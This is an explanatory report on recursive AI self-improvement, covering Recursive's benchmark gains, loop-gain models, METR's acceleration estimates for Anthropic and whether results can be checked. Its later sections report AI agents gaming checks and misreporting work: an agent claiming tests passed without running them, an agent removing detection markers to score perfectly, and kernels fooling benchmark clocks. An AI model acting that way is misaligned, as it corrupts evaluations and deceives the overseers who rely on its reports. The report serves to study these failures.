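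The comparison doesn't show which search was more efficient, because Recursive hasn't said how much computing power it used. A loose group of volunteers may also waste a lot of effort repeating one another's experiments. Still, this system found something that hundreds of agents had missed.

### Tables for two and three tokens

One of the largest gains came from giving the model a better short-term memory for neighbouring tokens. Socher presented this change as proof that the system did more than adjust settings.

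In an attention layer, each token has a *value*, a list of numbers that carries information to later tokens. The layer calculates how much of each value to pass on. The program that Recursive started from already had "value embeddings", which add numbers to a token's value from a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the layer direct access to the token's identity, however much earlier layers have changed its representation.

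A table of single tokens gives "dog" the same numbers in "hot dog" and "guard dog". The model can learn the difference, but that uses some of its limited capacity and training. Recursive's system added tables for runs of two and three tokens, so that "hot dog" could have its own numbers.

There are far too many combinations of tokens to give each its own row in a table. A vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, for example, would have 64 million possible pairs and 512 billion possible triples. The system therefore used *hashing*, a fixed rule that turns any combination into a row number in a much smaller table. The rule might, say, multiply the first token's number by 31 and the second's by 17, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Tokens 12 and 40 would then give 372 + 680 = 1,052, so the pair would use row 52 of a table with 100 rows.

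Put simply, the value that the layer uses for token x at position t becomes

v(xₜ) + g₂ × A[h(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)] + g₃ × B[h(xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)]

Here v is the original value, A and B are the tables for pairs and triples, and h is the hashing rule. The model learns the *gates* g₂ and g₃ during training. A gate close to zero removes most of its table's effect.

Gates are useful because hashing often puts unrelated pairs in the same row, so "hot dog" might get the same numbers as some other phrase. But most possible pairs rarely occur in real text, so a common phrase will usually dominate its row. Where the tables are more confusing than helpful, the model can use the gates to reduce their influence.

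The main advantage is speed, because looking up a row takes very little calculation. A model could also get this information from convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens, or from more attention, but both are slower. In a five-minute contest, any time saved can go into more training.

Socher called this one of several "truly interesting novel ideas", but its ingredients were not new. Facebook's fastText, a text-classification program from 2016, already stored runs of words in hashed tables. The system put such tables in a useful place, added gates and found that their benefits outweighed their overhead within five minutes. Plenty of good engineering research by people is also like this, but it falls far short of the creative leap that Thickstun has been waiting for.

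The gain came from several changes combined. The best programs also changed the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the attention mechanism, the extra training goals and the settings of the compiler, which translates the program for the chip. People find it tedious to search for many small changes that work together, but an automated system can keep searching all night.

The tables may help a large model less. A small model that trains for five minutes has little time to learn common phrases, so a table helps it a lot. A model that trains for months can learn most of those phrases anyway. Only a test at larger scale would show how much of the benefit remains.

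### Starting from a weaker program

Karpathy's starting program was already well tuned, so the people who wrote it deserve some of the credit for the final score. Recursive therefore ran a second search from a deliberately plain program, a standard transformer with the widely used AdamW optimiser. The score fell from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, an improvement of 11.8 per cent.

The result also beat the best program from autoresearch@home, though only by 0.0028, or 0.3 per cent. It was still much worse than the 0.9109 the system reached when it started from Karpathy's program. So the system could largely make up for a poor start, but it did much better with good human work to build on.

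The system may also have had human work to build on in the second search. The company acknowledges that the language models behind it may contain knowledge of many public techniques, including some that autoresearch@home used or invented. The run therefore shows that the system could choose from many ideas and combine them into a competitive program, which differed in several ways from the public one, but it doesn't prove that the system discovered those techniques itself.

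A benchmark released in December suggests that this kind of work is still hard for agents. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks contributed by about 60 researchers. They measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7 per cent, but no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the pre-training tasks.

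Recursive's system closed 11.8 per cent of the gap between its plain starting point and a perfect score of zero bits per byte. The tasks and baselines differ, so this doesn't mean that the system is twice as good as today's best models. A score of zero is impossible because nobody can predict every word of a text in advance, so even excellent work gets a low percentage on this scale.

### Two seconds off a training record

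The NanoGPT Speedrun instead fixes the model's quality and measures the training time. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. Loss again measures surprise, but here it is calculated per token with natural logarithms. A loss of 3.28 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between about 27 (e^3.28) equally likely ones. Entries in the main track can use at most 124 million active parameters, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*.

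The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By June 2026 contestants had set 83 records and brought the time down to 79.7 seconds, an average cut of about 4 per cent per record. Recursive's system cut the time by 2.8 per cent, to 77.5 seconds. That is less than the average, but the early records were much easier to break.

A student record from May 2026 is a better comparison. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before finding an improvement. They added a learned gate to one form of attention, which made training effective enough to drop 30 steps and cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. Recursive's gain was more than three and a half times as large. Socher's slide described it, fairly modestly, as similar to or larger than recent human contributions.

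Recursive made a stronger claim in its July announcement with Amazon, saying that the system had beaten "a two-year human leaderboard record". The contest was two years old, but the 79.7-second record that Recursive beat was probably only a few weeks old, since the record had still been 81.2 seconds in May. The leaderboard also wasn't purely human. METR (2026) reported that AI agents had received credit for four of the recent records by April, two months before Recursive's result.

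It is less certain that 77.5 seconds counts as an official record. Yiping Wang, whose post appears on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), gave the time as 77.34 seconds and linked to the contest's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The 0.16-second gap could easily come from timing the program on different occasions, but it is over a quarter of the Yale students' gain, so it matters who does the timing. The contest's organiser, Keller Jordan, validates records on hardware from the computing company Prime Intellect. An entrant's own time, even if accurate, is not the same as one he has validated, so the 77.5 seconds is best described as the result that Recursive reported.

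According to Recursive, its three scores were the best known in June, but it may no longer lead on these benchmarks. Contestants had taken 1.5 seconds off the speedrun record in the weeks before Recursive's entry, and the models that agents run on have improved a great deal since.

Commercial coding agents had also made progress on a related task. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published in May, Prime Intellect (2026) let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Claude Code cut the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2.0 per cent. This percentage can't be used to rank the agents against Recursive's system, which had more freedom, because Prime Intellect's agents could change only the optimiser and a few other settings. But publicly available agents could already make gains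 of this size, so the speedrun result is little evidence that Recursive has a special method. Recursive's win over the many agents in autoresearch@home is better evidence.

### Faster programs for the chips

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two large grids of numbers. Training or running a language model means calling kernels repeatedly, so even a slightly faster kernel can save a lot of money.

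Much of the skill in writing a kernel is moving data as little as possible. Suppose a model has to multiply some numbers, add a constant to each result and then replace every negative result with zero. Three separate kernels would write the results to the chip's main memory after each step and read them back for the next. One combined kernel can keep the results next to the processor and write them out only once. The arithmetic is the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for data.

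SOL-ExecBench, which Nvidia runs, contains 235 kernel-writing tasks taken from real workloads. SOL stands for "speed of light", meaning the fastest the hardware could do the job. One can estimate this limit by working out how long the chip would need to do all the arithmetic and how long to move all the data. If those times are 0.4 and 1.0 milliseconds, no kernel can finish in less than 1.0 milliseconds, even if it does both at once.

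A kernel scores 1.0 if it reaches the estimated limit and 0.5 if it only matches a well-optimised version in PyTorch, a standard software package for AI. The PyTorch version scores 0.5 however close it is to the limit, so Recursive's average of 0.754 doesn't mean that its kernels run at 75.4 per cent of the possible speed.

Socher showed these averages in July:

| Entry | Average score |
|---|---|
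| PyTorch baseline | 0.500 |
| Cursor | 0.564 |
| doubleAI | 0.690 |
| Best on the leaderboard | 0.699 |
| Recursive | 0.754 |

The earlier best score was 0.301 short of the limit, and Recursive closed 0.055 of that gap, or 18 per cent. The same gain is a 7.9 per cent rise in the score, or a 28 per cent increase in the lead over PyTorch. All three figures are correct, but the company's 18 per cent is the most informative because it accounts for how little room was left for improvement.

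This is arguably the most impressive of the three results. It covers 235 different problems, so a single lucky idea can't explain it. Socher said Recursive's system had found the best solution to nearly all of them. The system took a couple of days. He added that nobody on the team had spent a career writing kernels, which makes it less likely that human expertise explains the results.

The result also has the clearest practical use. Socher said that many large models use only about 30 per cent of the capacity of multibillion-dollar clusters. If better kernels raised that to 33 per cent, the owner would get a tenth more work from the same chips. Kernels aren't the only cause of the waste, however, because chips also sit idle while they wait for one another.

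Recursive worked with Nvidia to check these kernels for reward hacking. Nvidia knows its own chips and benchmark well, but it has also invested in Recursive, so the check was not fully independent.

### What Recursive did not disclose

Recursive released the programs that its system produced, so other people can inspect them and measure how fast they run. It did not release the system itself, so outsiders can't repeat the search that found the programs.

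The company also left out three facts that would help people judge the system:

- **The base models.** Recursive hasn't said which language models proposed the ideas and wrote the code. If they were the best commercial models, some of the credit belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI or another supplier, and other companies could get similar results by renting the same ones.
- **The cost.** There are no figures for the number of experiments, the number of chips or the total bill. A 2.8 per cent gain from 1,000 experiments would be much more impressive than the same gain from a million.
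- **The human input.** People chose the benchmarks and helped to check the results. Recursive hasn't said how often they also rewrote instructions, dropped failing lines of research or suggested ideas.

Others have been more open. Prime Intellect named the agents in its May experiment and reported that they used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, the chip time would cost about $42,000. The company's larger study of the same task, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 18 leading models in 153 autonomous runs, some of which lasted up to eight days. Clune and his colleagues had also published which models the Darwin Gödel Machine used and what it cost.

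A company has good reasons to keep a valuable method secret, and larger laboratories are hardly more open. Sarma and colleagues complain that those laboratories don't report, among other things, how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. But Recursive is asking people to believe in its system, and so far it has mostly shown them what the system made. The results show that the system, with whatever help it had, could beat strong public programs, but not how much of that success came from open-ended search, the base models or a large computing budget.

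It is also unclear how much the improvements matter outside small benchmarks. Prime Intellect, which has worked on the speedrun more than most, says it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale or be useful for training real models. The kernels are the most likely exception, because their tasks came from real workloads.

### How the results compare with Socher's test

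Socher acknowledged in July that these results fall short of his own test for recursive self-improvement. As far as outsiders can tell, the June system nearly meets the automation part of the test, but it changed two small language models and a collection of kernels rather than itself.

The results could still become part of a recursive loop if Recursive used the methods its system discovered to train a base model, then ran the system on that model. The improved AI would then carry out the next round of research. The company would first have to show that methods found in five-minute runs also work at the scale needed to produce a better researcher than the models it could rent.

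Recursive moved in that direction in October with Flint, the coding model that the same research system helped build. The loop would be complete only if Flint or a successor took over the research and did it better.

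## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Even if a successor to Flint took over Recursive's research and did it better, the loop could still die out after a few rounds. That depends on the *loop gain*, g, which is how much improvement one unit of improvement produces in the next round.

Suppose people improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system then finds another g units by itself. Those lead to g × g units in the round after that, and so on. The total is

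1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| Loop gain | After 1 further round | After 5 | After 20 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 64 | No limit |

A loop gain of 0.5 would double the value of every discovery people make. That would be worth a great deal to a company, but it would never cause an intelligence explosion. The self-optimising program in the earlier example gained 20 per cent and then 3 per cent, which is a loop gain of about 0.15.

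After one round, it is hard to tell which kind of loop one has, because the totals for 0.5 and 1.1 are still fairly close and a small error in measuring the improvement could hide the difference.

### Delay, lost gains and harder problems

The simple sum assumes that g stays the same and that rounds take no time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He measures capability by the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks. One unit of improvement cuts that cost, on average, by a factor of about 2.7. His version of the loop gain is a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

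R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much one unit of improvement could raise the productivity of later research. A fraction χ of that gain survives development, since some ideas fail their tests or never reach the next model. Research also gets harder after each unit, by an amount σ, because people and machines tend to find the easy improvements first. Small gains build on one another if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

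Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1.5 and σ is 1. If 60 per cent of the potential gain survives, R is 0.9 and the loop fades. If the company wastes less and 80 per cent survives, R is 1.2 and the loop amplifies itself, even though the AI is no cleverer. Burtsev adds that a company can achieve a high χ with people still in the loop, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently. A fully automatic system whose results often fail would have a low χ. Full automation, which Socher requires, is therefore separate from the strength of the loop.

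The time each development cycle takes limits how fast a strong loop can run. If R is 1.2, one complete cycle can multiply an advantage by at most 1.2, so doubling the advantage takes at least 3.8 cycles. That is nearly two years if each cycle takes six months, but under four months if each takes one month. More computing power can't overcome this limit unless it also shortens the cycle.

Harder problems can end the explosion partway. Burtsev illustrates this with a scale from 0 (today's capability) to 1 (the limit of current methods). He sets σ at 2/(1 − x), where x is the level reached so far, so research is twice as resistant halfway up the scale as it is today. If χ × a stayed at 5 (another invented figure), R would start at 2.5 and drop below 1 at level 0.6. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. In this example, the explosion would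 therefore end after AI passed human level but before it reached superintelligence. Progress would then continue more slowly unless someone found a new method that raised the limit.

In the basic model, extra compute speeds up research without changing R, because the problems also get harder at a faster rate. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that each improvement is speeding up the next, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. To tell the difference, researchers have to measure whether the improved system is better at making further improvements.

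### An agent that rewrites research agents

Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, tried to measure this directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise the score of a given piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. The tasks include training models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving another agent's harness. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent's code. The rewritten agent replaces the old one only if it does better.

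The experiment had better controls than most in this field. Every version had the same budget, so none could win by spending more. The agents saw one set of scores while they worked, but the outer loop judged them on a hidden set. Srikanth and colleagues also compared the results with the company's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, and tested the finished agents on four benchmarks not used in the search.

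In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Those seven raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' agent. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on the four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for that. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the agent cheated in 32 per cent of cases, down from 55 per cent, while the engineers' agent cheated in 39 per cent.

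Some of the changes support the founders' case for open-ended search. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final one keeps five styles of approach going at once, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, and regularly tries its best solution in a different style. It also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full record, which typically made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more money for further attempts. One rule it added was meant to stop it from choosing lucky results, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice.

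These results show that an automated search can build a better research agent, but they provide little evidence about the loop gain, because the engineers' agent made every rewrite in the main run. The improved agents got better at their tasks but never worked on their successors. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the last accepted version, but under the stricter definition it was automated research on agents.

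In a stricter follow-up, which they call the ignition test, the best agent from the first 50 steps did the rewriting for another 50, starting from its own code. For comparison, the engineers' agent did the same job from the same starting code. Each setup ran three times. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent, so by that measure the improved agent was no better at improving agents.

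It did get close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. If real, that difference would be a large gain in speed, but the runs varied too much for three of each to show whether it was. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that doing enough further runs to find out would be prohibitively expensive.

The gains also became less frequent. The first two accepted rewrites came within six steps, the other five took 79 more, and the last 14 steps produced none. The main run and both versions of the ignition test ended near 0.78, which suggests that they were approaching the limit of what a better harness could do with that base model on those tasks. Hyperagents had also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. A new base model might raise the limit, but AIDE² never changed its base models.

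### What METR found at Anthropic

Large laboratories retrain their base models all the time, so a strong loop is more likely to show up there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence, though it is heavily redacted. According to Infobae, METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

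The more precise figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that may be too narrow because the estimate depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different methods give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

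Much of the case for acceleration depends on models that the public hasn't seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the results from Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible because they continue the faster trend.

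METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

An earlier speed-up gives some reason for caution about that last step. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories started training models to reason at length. The faster pace lasted well over a year, at a time when AI did far less of the research than it does now. So it seems a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress for a long time without a strong feedback loop. METR may have had good evidence against a similar explanation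 at Anthropic, but any such evidence isn't public.

METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the likely obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

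Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said its models weren't yet packing two years of progress into one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

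### Faster researchers, slower progress

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

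The two sets of figures may still be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers could shrink to a twofold gain in AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps two to three times as fast.
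2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × compute).
3. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling discovery therefore takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers might need to be about 10 times faster just to keep up the doubled pace.

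The square root in the second step is an assumption, and a different exponent would change the result a lot. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to take a claim of twelvefold productivity to mean twelvefold progress.

### How much of the research Claude does

Knowing how much of the work of AI development AI already does helps in judging whether it can speed up that development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how companies divide their compute.

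Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how far that share alone could go. The law says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of model research and development that it was leading in September, and people did everything else at the old pace, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long and so go 1.35 times as fast. That isn't enough to explain a speed-up of 1.9 times, so AI must also be helping considerably with the work that people lead, if METR is right about the cause. (The calculation assumes that Claude's share of tasks is also its share of time.)

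In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that eight times the code still implies that researchers are more than twice as effective, provided the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

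In a March survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats that as very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as making people work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

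The most useful evidence for the loop is how well AI does each part of the research. On the fixed task of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude has improved much less at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

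Anthropic argues that better judgement may not be essential, because big ideas such as the transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is the best reply to Thickstun's complaint about missing creative leaps. But small gains also have to keep working at full scale. When Claude's agents nearly solved the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, their result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, which in Burtsev's terms means some of the gain was lost.

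OpenAI's figures show the same unevenness. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. But success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. By Amdahl's law, the weaker areas will increasingly limit the overall pace of research as the stronger ones speed up.

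### Naam's estimate after METR's report

Before METR published its findings, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The threshold is a loop gain of 1, so his estimate implies a present gain (g) of 0.1 to 0.2. By the formula 1/(1 − g), each unit of improvement would eventually produce 1.11 to 1.25 units in all. AI would be adding a useful 11 to 25 per cent to progress, far too little for an explosion.

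METR's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose people contribute one unit of progress in every round, and AI adds g times the previous round's progress, where g is the loop gain. If g is below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − g) times what people would manage alone. The same formula can be used to calculate g from a given pace.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace from 1 to 1.72. That corresponds to a loop gain of 1 − 1/1.72, or about 0.42. The same sum for the ends of METR's range gives the following:

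| Estimate | Pace with AI's help alone | Loop gain | How much stronger the loop must be to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.11 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 times |
| METR, low end (1.3 times) | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| METR, benchmark estimate (1.9 times) | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| METR, high end (3 times) | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

On this reading, Naam's estimate of the loop's strength now looks too low, though METR's lowest figure is still consistent with it. The benchmark estimate would put Anthropic nearly halfway to a self-sustaining loop.

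However, the calculation has a serious weakness because it assumes the pace has settled. If the pace is still climbing, the loop gain is higher than in the table and could already be above 1. A loop with a gain just above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, requires a gain above 1.

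The next few generations of models should help separate these possibilities. If Anthropic's progress stays at about twice the old rate while its models keep improving, the loop gain is probably below 1. If progress rises to three and then four times the old rate, with no new training method or jump in compute to explain it, Naam was wrong about more than the size of the gap. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as promising a report with the company's analysis of its speed, though he also defended withholding exactly what is driving it.

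Google DeepMind's paper *From AGI to ASI* treats the dynamics of recursive improvement as poorly understood, and the measurements so far support that view. One difficulty, which Burtsev draws from recent work on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, is that AI may improve itself at the same time as companies build larger models, find a new approach and have many AI systems work together. A rising benchmark score reflects all of these combined. The ignition test isolates the self-improvement loop, but so far only for harnesses and with six runs in total.

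### A loop with less compute

In Burtsev's model, more compute doesn't by itself make a loop self-amplifying, so a start-up with a good method could have an R above 1 while a giant with a wasteful development process stayed below it. Recursive also gets results sooner when it works on small models, because a training run can take five minutes rather than months. However, the company's June benchmarks didn't measure how much of each gain would remain at full scale.

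A self-amplifying loop can still be slow. In Burtsev's model, if a loop has an R of 1.2, a delay of six months and a σ of 1, a company that makes one unit of progress a year would see an advantage double in about five and a half years. A company that makes a tenth of a unit a year would need about 37 years, which is longer than any investor would wait.

By Cotra's square root, if Recursive had as many capable researchers as a rival, human and artificial, but a hundredth of the compute for experiments, it would make discoveries a tenth as fast. It would need 100 times as much research effort to catch up by effort alone, and artificial researchers need compute too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If 30 people at Recursive used agents at the higher rate for 250 days a year, it would cost the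 company about $173 million a year, more than a quarter of what it has raised. A large laboratory runs its own models and doesn't pay list price for them.

The loop may also run through the whole industry instead of any one company. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, so neither loop would last. If each gain at one company also produces 0.4 times as much gain at the other, the combined number is 1.1, and the gains grow with each round. If Recursive's agents run on models rented from its rivals, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did, the company is already part of such a network, because every better Claude or GPT improves its agents too. But everyone else who rents those models would also speed up, including companies with much more compute to take advantage of them.

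Recursive could strengthen its case by running its own ignition test. It would give the June system and a later version the same budget, starting program and set of new tasks, and have each build a successor. If the later version's successors were clearly better over enough runs, the company would have evidence of a loop that its rivals lack. Recursive has published no such comparison, and Weco AI's experience suggests that even a test confined to the harness would take a noticeable share of a start-up's budget.

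## Whether results can be checked as fast as they are produced

An ignition test, like every round of a self-improvement loop, is informative only if the evaluator can tell real improvements from false ones. A false gain can come from luck, which is more likely in a larger search, or from a flaw in the test, which a more sophisticated search is more likely to find.

Karpathy's training loop gives a realistic scale for an example. It kept 20 of roughly 700 overnight attempts, according to Bhavsar, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose that only 10 of the 700 really helped, and that the test recognised all 10 but also passed 1.5 per cent of the other 690. The loop would then keep about 20 changes, half of them useless. (Karpathy's real results were probably better than this, because the improvements also held on a model twice as deep.)

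The proportion gets worse as good ideas run out, even if the test stays the same:

| Useful changes among 700 attempts | Useful changes kept | Useless changes kept | Useless share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 51% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 84% |

A loop close to its limit therefore needs a stricter test than one that has just started. Rerunning the test removes most of the lucky results, but it doesn't help with a flaw in the test, because a program that causes a timing error once will cause it on every run.

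A false gain also distorts the rounds that follow. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds, and a new version still takes 100 but makes the clock read 60. The next candidate really does take only 80. The loop rejects it because 80 looks worse than 60, and keeps building on the version that still takes 100.

False gains can be very common. An earlier version of Weco AI's *SpecBench* (2026) found that the measured score improved but the real result did not in 73.8 per cent of attempts to speed up chip programs and 46.8 per cent of attempts at programming-contest problems. In the company's later AIDE² experiment, the rate of reward hacking fell as the agents got better at research, but they still cheated in about a third of cases.

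### An agent that disabled a check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports reward hacking in a side experiment described in an appendix. When the base model had a lot of text to keep track of, it sometimes invented tool results. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers used their loop to search for an agent that would stop doing this.

Each agent attempted three software tasks, each worth up to 2 points. It earned the first point for not inventing results, and could then earn up to one more for actually using its tools throughout. To detect invented results, the researchers' software added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

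The best honest agent scored 1.67 in 150 rounds. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it removed the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. Without them, the check could not detect whether the model was still inventing results, so anyone judging by scores alone would have picked the wrong agent.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code would be hard under Recursive's plan, because Socher wants the system to have full access to itself and GV expects it to write its own benchmarks. A safer design would keep at least one evaluator where the system can't read or change it.

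### Kernels that fooled the clock

Recursive had the same trouble with its chip programs in June. Some candidates exploited the way the test measured time or stored earlier results, and the company had to tighten its audit as the search improved.

Other agents had already tried similar tricks on this benchmark. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) sorts these tricks into three groups. Some programs did part of the work where the clock didn't measure it. Others saved an answer from an earlier run and returned it during the timed one. The rest interfered with the test or calculated less precisely than the task required.

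The benchmark now checks correctness several times with random inputs, clears the chip's cache before each timed run and checks that nothing has altered the timing functions. A language model also reads every submission before it runs. The estimated speed limit also helps catch cheating, because if a program appears to beat it, either the program is cheating or the estimate is wrong. But this check catches only impossibly fast results. If the limit is 1.0 milliseconds and an honest program takes 2.0, the check would miss a cheating program timed at 1.3, which would look like a well-optimized one.

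Stricter tests may also reject real improvements. To stop programs from hiding work, the benchmark forbids running several streams of operations on the chip at once, which some legitimate programs do to save time.

As a last safeguard, people review any solution that is about to become part of the benchmark's new baseline, because new exploits still appear occasionally. They can do this for 235 problems, but a large search would produce too many solutions for them to review. If a loop running 28,800 experiments a day on 100 chips kept changes at the same rate as Karpathy's, people would have to review about 820 changes a day. At half an hour each, that would take 51 people working full days, far more than Recursive employed in May. The company could instead review only the finished program, but by then the search might have spent days building on a false gain.

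### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The loops described so far improved programs. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's 2026 experiment on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The teacher labelled examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way for the student to learn more from those labels than the teacher knew. The measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

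PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here s is the student's score, w is the weak teacher's score, and c is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. For example, the teacher might score 60 per cent and the student 80 per cent with correct labels. If a new method brings the student to 75 per cent, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a remote grader for scoring. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

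The agents had an advantage, because the researchers only tuned existing methods and had much less working time. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, and some exploited this. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Wen and colleagues concede that the test data had in effect become practice data, so 0.97 is probably too high. But luck doesn't explain the whole lead, because the best method also worked on two sets of problems that the agents had not used to develop it.

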